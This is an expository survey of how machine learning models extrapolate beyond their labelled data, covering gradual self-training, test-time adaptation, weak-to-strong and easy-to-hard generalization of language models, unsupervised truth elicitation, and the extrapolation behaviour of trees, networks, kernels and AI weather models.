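Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit on how fast errors can grow in this procedure. A developer has labelled data from the first stage and unlabelled data from each later stage. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), the model for stage t is the function f that minimizes

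Σ ℓ(f(x), hₜ₋₁(x)),

where the sum covers the inputs x from that stage, ℓ is the loss and hₜ₋₁ is the previous model. The proof of Kumar and colleagues makes four assumptions:

- At every stage, some linear classifier separates most cases of the two classes by a margin of at least 1/R. It can be a different classifier each time.
- Between stages, no case has to move farther than a distance ρ to turn each class's old distribution into its new one, and ρ is smaller than the margin.
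- The proportions of the two classes stay the same.
- The inputs have a limited average size.

They measure errors by the ramp loss, which is 0 for a case on the correct side of the boundary by the full margin, rises to 1 at the boundary, and stays at 1 for any wrong prediction. After one stage,

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × old loss + α* + sampling error.

Here α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could achieve on the new data, and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled cases.

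In the example on a line, the margin is 0.5 and each move is 0.4, so R = 2 and the multiplier is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. A model that starts with zero loss and has unlimited data keeps zero loss. If the initial loss is 0.1%, the first term alone allows a loss of 1% after one stage, 10% after two and 100% after three. Smaller moves lower the multiplier towards 2, but covering the same distance then takes more of them.

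This growth can actually occur. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss doubles every two stages, even with unlimited unlabelled data. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) reports that later work reduced the dependence on the number of stages from exponential to linear. That work must use different assumptions, because the constructed case satisfies the original ones.

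Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first was artificial, with two classes of points that gradually changed position and spread. The second used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, rotated by angles that increased from 0 to 60 degrees. The third contained American high school portraits, which the model had to classify by gender. This dataset had 2,000 labeled portraits from 1905 to 1935, then 14,000 unlabeled ones, and a target set from 1969 to 1973.

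| Training method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled data only | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target inputs | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled inputs together | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two methods used the same unlabelled images, so the gain on rotated digits came from using them in order. The portraits are better evidence for real applications because nobody designed their shift, but the gain on them was much smaller. The original model was 98% accurate on held-out portraits from the labelled years, so gradual self-training recovered about 8 of the 23 percentage points lost to the shift.

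The method also needs regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels. Without it, a model already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so training on them need not change it. The same is true if the pseudo-labels are probabilities instead of definite classes, since the existing model reproduces them exactly. In a separate comparison on rotated digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% without regularization and to 44.1% with probabilities as labels. Regularization helped almost as much with ten times as many images.

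### What intermediate data must look like

Intermediate data must contain examples that are partway between the start and the target. Kumar and colleagues tested a different kind of gradual change, replacing another twentieth of the nearly upright digits at each stage with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The mixture changed slowly, but no image was rotated by 30 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 33.0% from self-training directly on the target.

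Even one real intermediate stage can help. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) used a single stage between upright digits and digits rotated by 60 degrees. Its method was most accurate when that stage was near 30 degrees. Accuracy was slightly lower and more variable when the stage was close to either end, and lower still with no intermediate stage.

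A camera that ages or a population that changes over the years produces intermediate data naturally, but only if someone keeps it. A robot's images also show ground at every distance, and the robot can replace pseudo-labels with real ones by applying later labels to earlier views. In other problems, the intermediate cases may not exist. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) says unlabelled intermediate data are often impractical to obtain, and its method creates synthetic data by editing patches of the original images. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes other methods that generate intermediate data, including some that follow an optimal-transport path, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement.

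Synthetic stages are built on an assumed path, and they provide no evidence that the classes followed it. Suppose we see only the start and end of the example on a line, with groups centred at −1 and 1, then at 1 and 3. The path that minimizes the total squared distance moved shifts both groups by 2. Self-training along this path labels every case correctly if the classes did move that way. But if class 1 stayed at 1 while class 0 jumped from −1 to 3, we would see the same inputs and choose the same path, and every label would be wrong.

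### When neighbours correct wrong labels

Pseudo-labels can sometimes correct themselves without intermediate stages. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, gave conditions for this. Two inputs count as neighbours if small changes or standard alterations, such as crops of an image, can turn both into the same input. For a set V of inputs from one class, let N(V) contain V and all its neighbours. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

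P(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P(V), 1}

for every V that makes up no more than a share a of the class. With c = 6, for example, any 2% of dog photographs must have a neighbourhood that contains at least 12% of dog photographs.

If a model mislabels those 2% and labels the rest of the neighbourhood correctly, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by five to one. Training then penalizes a new model both for disagreeing with the pseudo-labels and for giving neighbours different labels. The total penalty is usually lowest when the new model corrects the isolated errors.

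The theorem requires the original model to mislabel less than a third of every class and the expansion factor to exceed 3. Let c now be the smaller of that factor and 1/ā, where ā is the model's error rate on its worst class. Let μ be the share of cases whose true class changes under the permitted alterations. A new model that minimizes the combined penalty satisfies

new error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × old error + [2c / (c − 1)] × μ.

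If the original model is wrong on 10% of each class, the expansion factor is 6 and μ is 0.1%, the new error is at most 4% + 0.24% = 4.24%. As the expansion factor falls towards 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

After the sudden shift of 2 on the line, the model mislabels all of class 0, so there are no correct labels nearby to spread. Expansion also fails if a class contains an isolated group, such as a breed of dog that looks unlike every other breed. The model can then give the whole group the same wrong label, leaving its members with no correctly labelled neighbours.

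Wei and colleagues examined the condition with an image generator, which let them search far more images than a dataset contains. They found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified images, while the nearest of 100,000 sampled images were much farther away. This makes expansion plausible for ordinary photographs. It doesn't show that a model is right about two thirds of every class in a new target region, and checking that requires labels. (The next section covers strong models trained on weaker models' labels.)

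### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives during use. *Tent* (2020) does this by minimizing the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, a prediction of 70% and 30% has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Each update therefore makes predictions more confident, whether or not they are right. Wei and colleagues note that in certain settings this is equivalent to self-training with new pseudo-labels at every step.

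Tent changes only a few of the model's parameters, all in its batch normalization layers. For each internal feature, these layers subtract the average over a batch of inputs and divide by the standard deviation. If fog alters a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the new batch's average removes the change. The layers then apply a scale and an offset, which Tent adjusts to lower the entropy of the model's predictions.

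A model can reach zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class with complete certainty, a useless outcome called collapse. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies another shortcut, in which the model inflates the scores behind its probabilities, raising its confidence without improving its predictions. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence of success. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of one method that ended with entropies of 0.247 and 0.241 but accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%, respectively.

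Collapse is more likely in three situations:

- **Small batches.** The average over a few images is a poor estimate of the average over all of them, so batch normalization distorts the features.
- **Skewed classes.** If a batch contains only cows, subtracting its average removes much of what identifies a cow.
- **Large shifts.** Many initial predictions are wrong, and adaptation reinforces them. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) found that a shift can merge distinct classes inside the model before adaptation begins. *CAMA* (2026) similarly found that image corruption biases a model's predictions, and that minimizing entropy amplifies this bias.

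*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects on ImageNet-C at its most severe level of corruption. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to images from 1,000 classes. The two networks tested were a ResNet with batch normalization and a vision transformer that normalized each image separately.

| Test images | ResNet, unadapted | ResNet with Tent | Transformer, unadapted | Transformer with Tent | Transformer with SAR |
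|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
| All corruptions mixed | 18.0% | 2.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. Avoiding batch normalization greatly improved average accuracy, but some failures remained. When the transformer received images one at a time, Tent raised its average accuracy by 18 points but lowered its accuracy on one type of noise from 6.7% to 1.0%. SAR, the method Niu and colleagues proposed, ignores inputs whose predictions have high entropy, favours parameters for which small changes hardly affect the entropy, and restores the original model if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

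### How well test-time adaptation works now

Adaptation can work very well on short, well-mixed streams. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested a ResNet on small images from ten classes, with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across the 75 combinations, and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the most severe level. Recalculating the batch averages alone, without minimizing entropy, gave 12.2 of those points, so most of the gain came from correcting the features rather than from the model's own predictions.

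Each method tested reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations, mostly those with mild corruptions, on which the original model already did well. No method collapsed during a continuous run of 256 batches, but this was a short test with only ten classes.

Newer methods don't always improve on older ones. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods for adapting models that match images with text. On ten specialized datasets, the model CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation and 57.8% with an early method called TPT. None of the six later methods that, like TPT, adapt to each image separately did better, although another method that learned from the stream of earlier images reached 59.4%. On another model, SigLIP, six of seven methods lowered average accuracy on these datasets, though some gained three or four points on variants of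 ImageNet. Sheng and colleagues also found that gains in accuracy often made the models less trustworthy on measures such as calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Adapting a model over long streams of data remains difficult. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested a ResNet on sequences in which one corruption gradually gave way to another. On the hardest sequences, the unadapted model was right 1.27% of the time, and seven of 13 existing methods did worse. The best of the 13 reached 15.41% by returning the model to its original state at fixed intervals.

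Lim and colleagues' own method reached 22.21%. It measures how strongly each batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes and compares this with a running average. When the concentration exceeds the average, it resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the difference is large. On the easiest sequences, where the unadapted model scored 33.89%, the method reached 51.41%.

The method's settings were chosen on a held-out part of the hardest benchmark, which a developer without target labels could not do. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical images, warns that results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate. Developers often use entropy to choose these settings, but it fluctuates too much under a shift to be reliable. The conditions of use also matter. In *Tempora* (2026), which evaluates methods under time limits,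 a method designed for streams with related consecutive inputs did worse than no adaptation in all 240 cases.

Without labels, nobody can tell whether a long run of identical predictions means that the model has collapsed or that the inputs all belong to one class. Lim and colleagues' method may reset the model in either case. When they made the method more sensitive, it reset the model unnecessarily more often, but accuracy improved.

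## Training language models on questions people can check and using them on harder ones

People answer less reliably as questions get harder, so language models have few trusted labels for hard questions. The shortage is similar to the one for distant objects, with a person's answer to a school arithmetic problem being as trustworthy as stereo vision is for a bush 5 metres away. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people with physics doctorates, or studying for them, can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics questions wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million lines of complicated code, which no reviewer could reliably judge to be safe or dangerous.

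Here the labelled region is the set of questions that people can answer reliably, and the target region is the set of harder ones. A robot can identify a distant bush by driving up to it, but people may never be able to check the answer to a hard question. Researchers therefore experiment on hard questions with known answers, and use those answers to score the model but not to train it.

Researchers have tried three approaches. In easy-to-hard generalization, a model trains on correct answers to easy questions. In weak-to-strong generalization, it trains on a weaker supervisor's answers to the hard questions, including the mistakes. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and looks for answers that are consistent with one another. All three rely on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. If pretraining has already taught the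 model how to answer the hard questions, further training only has to get it to give those answers.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Difficulty is harder to measure than distance. Hase and colleagues used seven measures of it: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and a score based on how well other models predicted the answer. The measures agreed only weakly about which questions were hard, but the accuracy of Llama 2, an open language model, fell as difficulty rose on each measure.

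The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems. In the main experiment, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples into the prompt of the largest Llama 2 model and then asked it a hard question. They calculated

supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U),

where E is the accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, H is the accuracy after hard examples and U is the accuracy with no examples. If these are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy examples recover 80% of the gap. In the experiments, they recovered between 70% and 100% on all six of the human measures of difficulty.

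Training on easy examples could even be better than training on hard ones. When Hase and colleagues assumed that labeling a hard question costs twice as much as labeling an easy one, spending the same budget on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Training on easy questions also gave higher accuracy on the high-school and college questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

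The ratio measures how much of the benefit of hard labels the easy ones provide, not how accurate the model is. If accuracy is 50% with no examples and 52% with hard ones, easy examples can recover the whole gap and still leave almost half the answers wrong. Ten examples are too few to teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. Some of that knowledge could be memorized answers, because nobody could check whether the test questions had appeared in the pretraining data.

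The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, so these percentages are better evidence that easy-to-hard generalization occurs than of how far it extends today.

Results on chess puzzles show more clearly where generalization from easy to hard questions stops. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further after pretraining) on puzzles below a chosen difficulty, measured by an Elo rating based on how often people solve each puzzle. Models trained only on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1200 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on the hardest puzzles they did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. Average accuracy over all the test puzzles still rose, so the average alone would not have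 revealed this decline.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of a system that knows more than people do. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned the large model on those labels, and separately fine-tuned a copy of it on the correct ones. This gave three accuracies to compare:

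performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Hase's ratio starts from the unaided large model instead, which matters because a large model can beat a small teacher before any training. On chess, some students taught by much weaker models did worse than the same large model with no fine-tuning at all.

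Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Most effective addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
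| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers; over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%; hardly ever over 20% | Practice at predicting the text of the replies: 10 to 20 points more |

The improvement on chess resembles gradual self-training, since each model in the chain learned from one only somewhat weaker than itself. The third task is closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results.

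A student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake and recover none of the gap. The students avoided this partly because they trained on limited data for a short time. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more than continuing to the end. But Burns and colleagues found that moment using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have in the target region.

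Their confidence loss tries to prevent copying without correct labels. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the teacher's probability of "yes", and let s be 1 if the student's own probability is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The student trains towards

target = (1 − α)w + αs,

where α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

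This method combines self-training with a teacher's labels and, like self-training, fails if the student's confident disagreements with the teacher are wrong. It also requires knowing how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. They got negative results with confidence losses when the data were very unbalanced.

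### When a student can surpass its teacher

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, explain the student's advantage by the presence of two kinds of pattern in the data. A weak model can use the easy pattern, but only a strong model can use the hard one. The student learns the hard pattern from cases that contain both, because the teacher labels those cases correctly. The share of such cases is the overlap density. (This is a different use of "overlap" from the condition on labelled and target inputs.)

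Suppose a teacher recognizes negative film reviews only by plain insults such as "terrible", while the student can also detect sarcasm. Of 400 sarcastic reviews, all negative, 100 also contain an insult, and the teacher labels 95 of those correctly. It guesses on the other 300 and gets half right. The teacher therefore labels 245 of the 400 reviews "negative", so the student can learn that sarcasm indicates a negative review and apply this to reviews with no insults.

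The result depends on the teacher guessing at random. If the teacher instead takes sarcastic praise literally and labels 90% of those 300 reviews positive, only 125 of the 400 are labeled negative. The student would then learn that sarcasm indicates a positive review. The sensor that mistook dry grass for an obstacle had the same problem.

Shin and colleagues also state a condition under which the student must correct some of its teacher's errors, based on a 2024 framework by Hunter Lang and others. Like the expansion condition in the previous section, it requires correctly labelled cases to have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Within one class, let ε be the teacher's error rate on cases with only the hard pattern, and let d be how often the student disagrees with the teacher on them. Let a be how often the student disagrees with the teacher on correctly labelled overlap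 cases, and b how often its answers there are unstable between neighbours. If c measures how strongly those cases expand into the wrongly labelled ones, then

student's error ≤ d + ε − 2cε(1 − a − b).

For example, if ε = 0.4, d = 0.3, c = 0.8 and a = b = 0.05, the student corrects at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the teacher's errors, which leaves 11.2% of the cases wrong. Those corrections account for 28.8 of the 30 points of disagreement, and the remaining 1.2 points could be new mistakes. The student's error is therefore at most 12.4%, compared with the teacher's 40%.

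A related idea, coverage expansion, concerns cases that the teacher leaves unlabelled. The student can extend correct labels to these cases only if they have neighbours among the labelled ones.

Shin and colleagues tested their account by using a small Qwen model to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 19 datasets. To estimate which cases contained both patterns (overlap cases), they assumed that the teacher has low confidence on cases with only the hard pattern, then looked for high-confidence cases that resembled those. The student's advantage generally grew with the estimated share of overlap cases in its training data. This evidence is suggestive, but the account is difficult to refute this way, because failures can be explained by either too little overlap or poor detection of it. The detection method would also fail if the teacher were confidently wrong about sarcasm.

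### Looking for truth without labels

Unsupervised elicitation starts from the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. In 2022, Burns and other co-authors proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses this fact to read answers from a model's internal activity. The software adds "true" to a claim in one prompt and "false" in another, then records the list of numbers inside the model at the end of each. It trains a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of those numbers, to turn each list into a probability. If p and q are the probabilities for the two versions, training minimizes

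(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. Together, the terms favour consistent and confident answers.

Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any other property that reverses between the two versions. Suppose each claim states that one solution to a problem is better than another, and a professor in the prompt has endorsed one of the two. A probe that gives p = 1 and q = 0 when the professor agrees with the claim, and the reverse otherwise, has zero loss even if the professor is wrong half the time, so the loss can't distinguish it from a probe that detects truth.

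A simpler method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the two versions differ most. Other methods use only prompts. In bootstrapped prompting, a model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again, repeating this for several rounds. Such methods had done well on standard benchmarks, but the benchmarks may have been too easy.

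### The stress tests of 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on data chosen to lack three convenient properties of earlier benchmarks. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, using a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

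The first test added features that a model might notice more readily than truth. Each item in one dataset had a correct and an incorrect solution to the same arithmetic word problem. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy more because it was the most prominent feature to the model.

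Features that occur naturally in text caused even clearer failures. One dataset contained political statements from a fact-checking website, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning, and the same was true when it asked about accuracy, except for groups of PCA probes. In a dataset of news-site comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

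In the second test, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. CCS and PCA were designed for data in which half the solutions are correct, but a developer without labels can't ensure that balance. Both methods first subtract the average activity for "true" prompts and the average for "false" prompts, to remove the effect of the added word. If every solution is correct, every "true" version is right and every "false" version is wrong, so the subtraction should also remove information about truth. As expected, both methods did much worse on such data. By the same argument, they should also fail when every solution is incorrect, but they did as well as they had on balanced data, or better. The easy-to-hard probe was unaffected because it didn't use these training examples.

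The third test mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, which have no factual answer. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G is the set of scores for arithmetic, P is the set for political opinions, Var is the variance and μ is the average. If the averages are equal and the variances are 4 for arithmetic and 0.2 for opinions, the result is 2/2.1, or 95%. If the scores for opinions spread just as widely, it is 50%.

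Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUC above 0.8 on arithmetic. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Some other methods learned to separate arithmetic from politics.

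Two possible remedies helped only sometimes. The first was to train a probe on both the CCS loss and easy labelled statements, so that the easy labels might rule out irrelevant features. The second was to combine many probes, in case at least some had learned the right feature. No method did well on all three tests.

The tests favoured the methods in some ways. Unsupervised training doesn't determine which end of a probe's scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the better direction. They also chose which layer of the model to read by its performance on the original arithmetic problems. But the third test was artificially hard, because arithmetic and politics differ so much that a probe can easily separate them by topic. The researchers didn't fine-tune any models, so they didn't test weak-to-strong training. Their most important warning is that a developer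 without correct labels could see confident, consistent answers and not realize that they tracked political leaning.

### What the labels point to

Optimists argue that a pretrained model already has the concept of a correct answer, and that labels only need to identify it. If so, easy labels can work as well as hard ones, because both identify the same concept. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their weak teacher's errors, even though training rewarded them for copying. They also trained a linear probe on correct labels to read answers from a model. The probe was 72% accurate before the model was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels and 78% accurate afterwards, so the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find.

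One objection is that pretraining text contains many human answers to similar questions, which might make correct answers unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. A teacher with 56.6% accuracy trained a student that reached 64.2%, compared with a ceiling of 74.9%. The student's only category labels came from the teacher. But people recognize objects well, so this doesn't establish that the same would happen with knowledge nobody has.

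Sceptics argue that a model trained on easy questions may learn a different concept that agrees with the truth on those questions. Burns and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Paul Christiano and others that a model trained on human answers might learn to predict what a person would say. The correct answer and the answer a person would give are the same on every question that people get right, so both fit the labels from those questions equally well.

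The weak-to-strong experiments probably understate this risk. By training on human writing, a language model becomes good at predicting what people believe, but it would learn little about the mistakes a particular small model makes. A student might therefore copy a person's errors more easily than a small model's. The test with the professor is closer to the sceptics' case, because the methods could find someone's opinion instead of the truth, and most tended to do so.

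Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, provide a model of learning that makes the disagreement more precise. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, each with its own rule β for turning an input x into an answer. After seeing a teacher's labelled examples in its prompt, the model gives concept k a weight proportional to

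αₖ exp[−Σ(y′ − βₖ·x)²],

where αₖ is the concept's initial weight and y′ is the teacher's label. Suppose two concepts start with equal weights, and their average squared errors on the teacher's labels are 1 for the correct concept and 2 for the other. After ten examples, the correct concept is ahead by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, although it fits none of the labels exactly. This supports the optimists, because a flawed teacher can still identify the right concept.

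But if the mixture also contains the concept "what this teacher would answer", which fits every label, that concept beats the correct one by the same factor of 22,000. Somerstep and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the teacher's rule is unrelated to every concept except the correct one. Their proof therefore shows that weak labels are enough if no other concept resembles the teacher's errors, and the sceptics doubt that this condition holds.

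The model also implies that fine-tuning may not be the best way to use weak labels, because it gives a result somewhere between the teacher and the original strong model, each of which is wrong in its own way. Somerstep and colleagues instead put some of the teacher's examples in the strong model's prompt, ask it to answer the remaining questions again, and train on the new answers. In one example, a weak model told to talk like a pirate wrongly named John Wayne as the star of *The Left Handed Gun*. Given other pirate answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 copied the style but correctly named Paul Newman. The teacher's style was easy to separate from its factual errors in this case, but a person's reasoning is often much more closely connected to their mistaken beliefs.

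The evidence that large models contain the right concept is strong for questions whose answers people already know. The evidence that training labels will select that concept is much weaker. The most informative labels would come from questions on which truth and common belief differ. For example, training on corrected misconceptions would count against the concept "what most people believe". But it would not rule out "what experts believe", which fails only on questions that experts get wrong, and nobody has correct labels for those.

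## Choosing a model by what it predicts past the edge of its data

When training labels fit two concepts equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. With a single numerical input, we can work out the result exactly. For example, we can train four models on values of y = x² for x between 0 and 1 and compare their predictions at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

| Model | Prediction at x = 3 | What continues past x = 1 |
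|---|---:|---|
| Decision tree | About 1 | The average label near the edge |
| ReLU network that keeps its slope at the edge | 5 | A straight line |
| Gaussian process with zero mean and a smooth local kernel | About 0 | Nothing |
| Quadratic | 9 | The whole formula |

All four models can fit the training data closely, so testing them on more cases between 0 and 1 gives little reason to prefer one. A more useful test is to compare what each predicts past x = 1 with what we know about the process. The quadratic is right here only because the true function is quadratic. If y were the flow through a pump that reaches full power at x = 1, the right answer at x = 3 would be 1, and only the tree would be close.

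### How trees, networks and kernels continue

A decision tree divides the inputs into cells using thresholds such as x > 0.95, and predicts the average training label in each cell. If 0.95 is the tree's highest threshold for x, changing x from 0.97 to 3,000 doesn't change the prediction. Random forests and gradient boosting average or add the predictions of many such trees, so their predictions are also constant past the edge of the data.

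A neural network with rectified linear units (ReLUs) continues in a straight line instead. A ReLU outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network with one layer of them computes

f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ).

Each unit adds one bend, at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ, and f is straight between bends. If all the bends lie between 0 and 1, the network approximates the parabola by short straight pieces. The last piece has a slope of about 2, so the network predicts about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3.

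The training data don't force the network's bends to lie within the range of the training data. A unit that is active only above x = 1.5 outputs zero for every training case, so gradient descent never changes it and it keeps its random starting weights. If those weights give it a slope of 4, it adds 4 × (3 − 1.5) = 6 to the prediction at x = 3, raising it from 5 to 11. Two networks with identical training errors can therefore make very different predictions past the edge of the data.

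An ordinary ReLU network with many layers and inputs also consists of a finite number of linear pieces. Any ray from the origin eventually enters a piece it never leaves, and from there the output follows a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Keyulu Xu and others proved a similar result for two-layer networks so wide that there is no last bend: the slope along each ray approaches a constant. Their proof assumes gradient descent on squared error and a network wide enough that training hardly changes its weights. They also showed that such a network can learn a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. For a curve such as x², the straight line will be wrong far enough out. Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. For example, the output of a layer of tanh units levels off, as a decision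 tree's does.

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, x′) = exp[−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²].

The kernel k measures similarity, and ℓ sets how quickly it falls with distance. With ℓ = 0.3, the similarity between 3 and the nearest training input, 1, is about 0.0000000002, so the prediction returns to zero, the average assumed before training. The estimated uncertainty also returns to its starting level, which gives the user a warning that the tree and the network don't provide. With the kernel k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)², the same method instead fits a quadratic and predicts 9.

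According to a theorem Pedro Domingos published in 2020, a trained network can also be written as a sum over its training cases. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to the training methods developers use in practice, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLUs. In this sum, two inputs count as similar if a training step on one changes the output for the other, however far apart they are. For a straight line f(x) = ax + b, the similarity is xx′ + 1. A training case at x′ = 1 therefore has twice as much influence at x = 3 as at x = 1, which is why a line keeps its slope past the data, where the Gaussian process falls back to zero.

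### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting can test large networks at the edge of their data, because their forecasts can be compared with physical models' forecasts of the same events. AI weather models learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Physical models calculate their forecasts from equations for how the atmosphere moves.

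Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, then trained other versions without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or stronger. They tested every version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

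The versions trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, though they underestimated the storms' strength. In forecasts from the versions trained without strong storms, storms stopped intensifying soon after their pressure fell past 988 hectopascals, and the pressure barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, these versions predicted that it would weaken. They were as accurate on ordinary weather as the versions trained on all the data, so a general test would not have revealed the problem. Removing a random quarter of the data did not do the same harm, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause.

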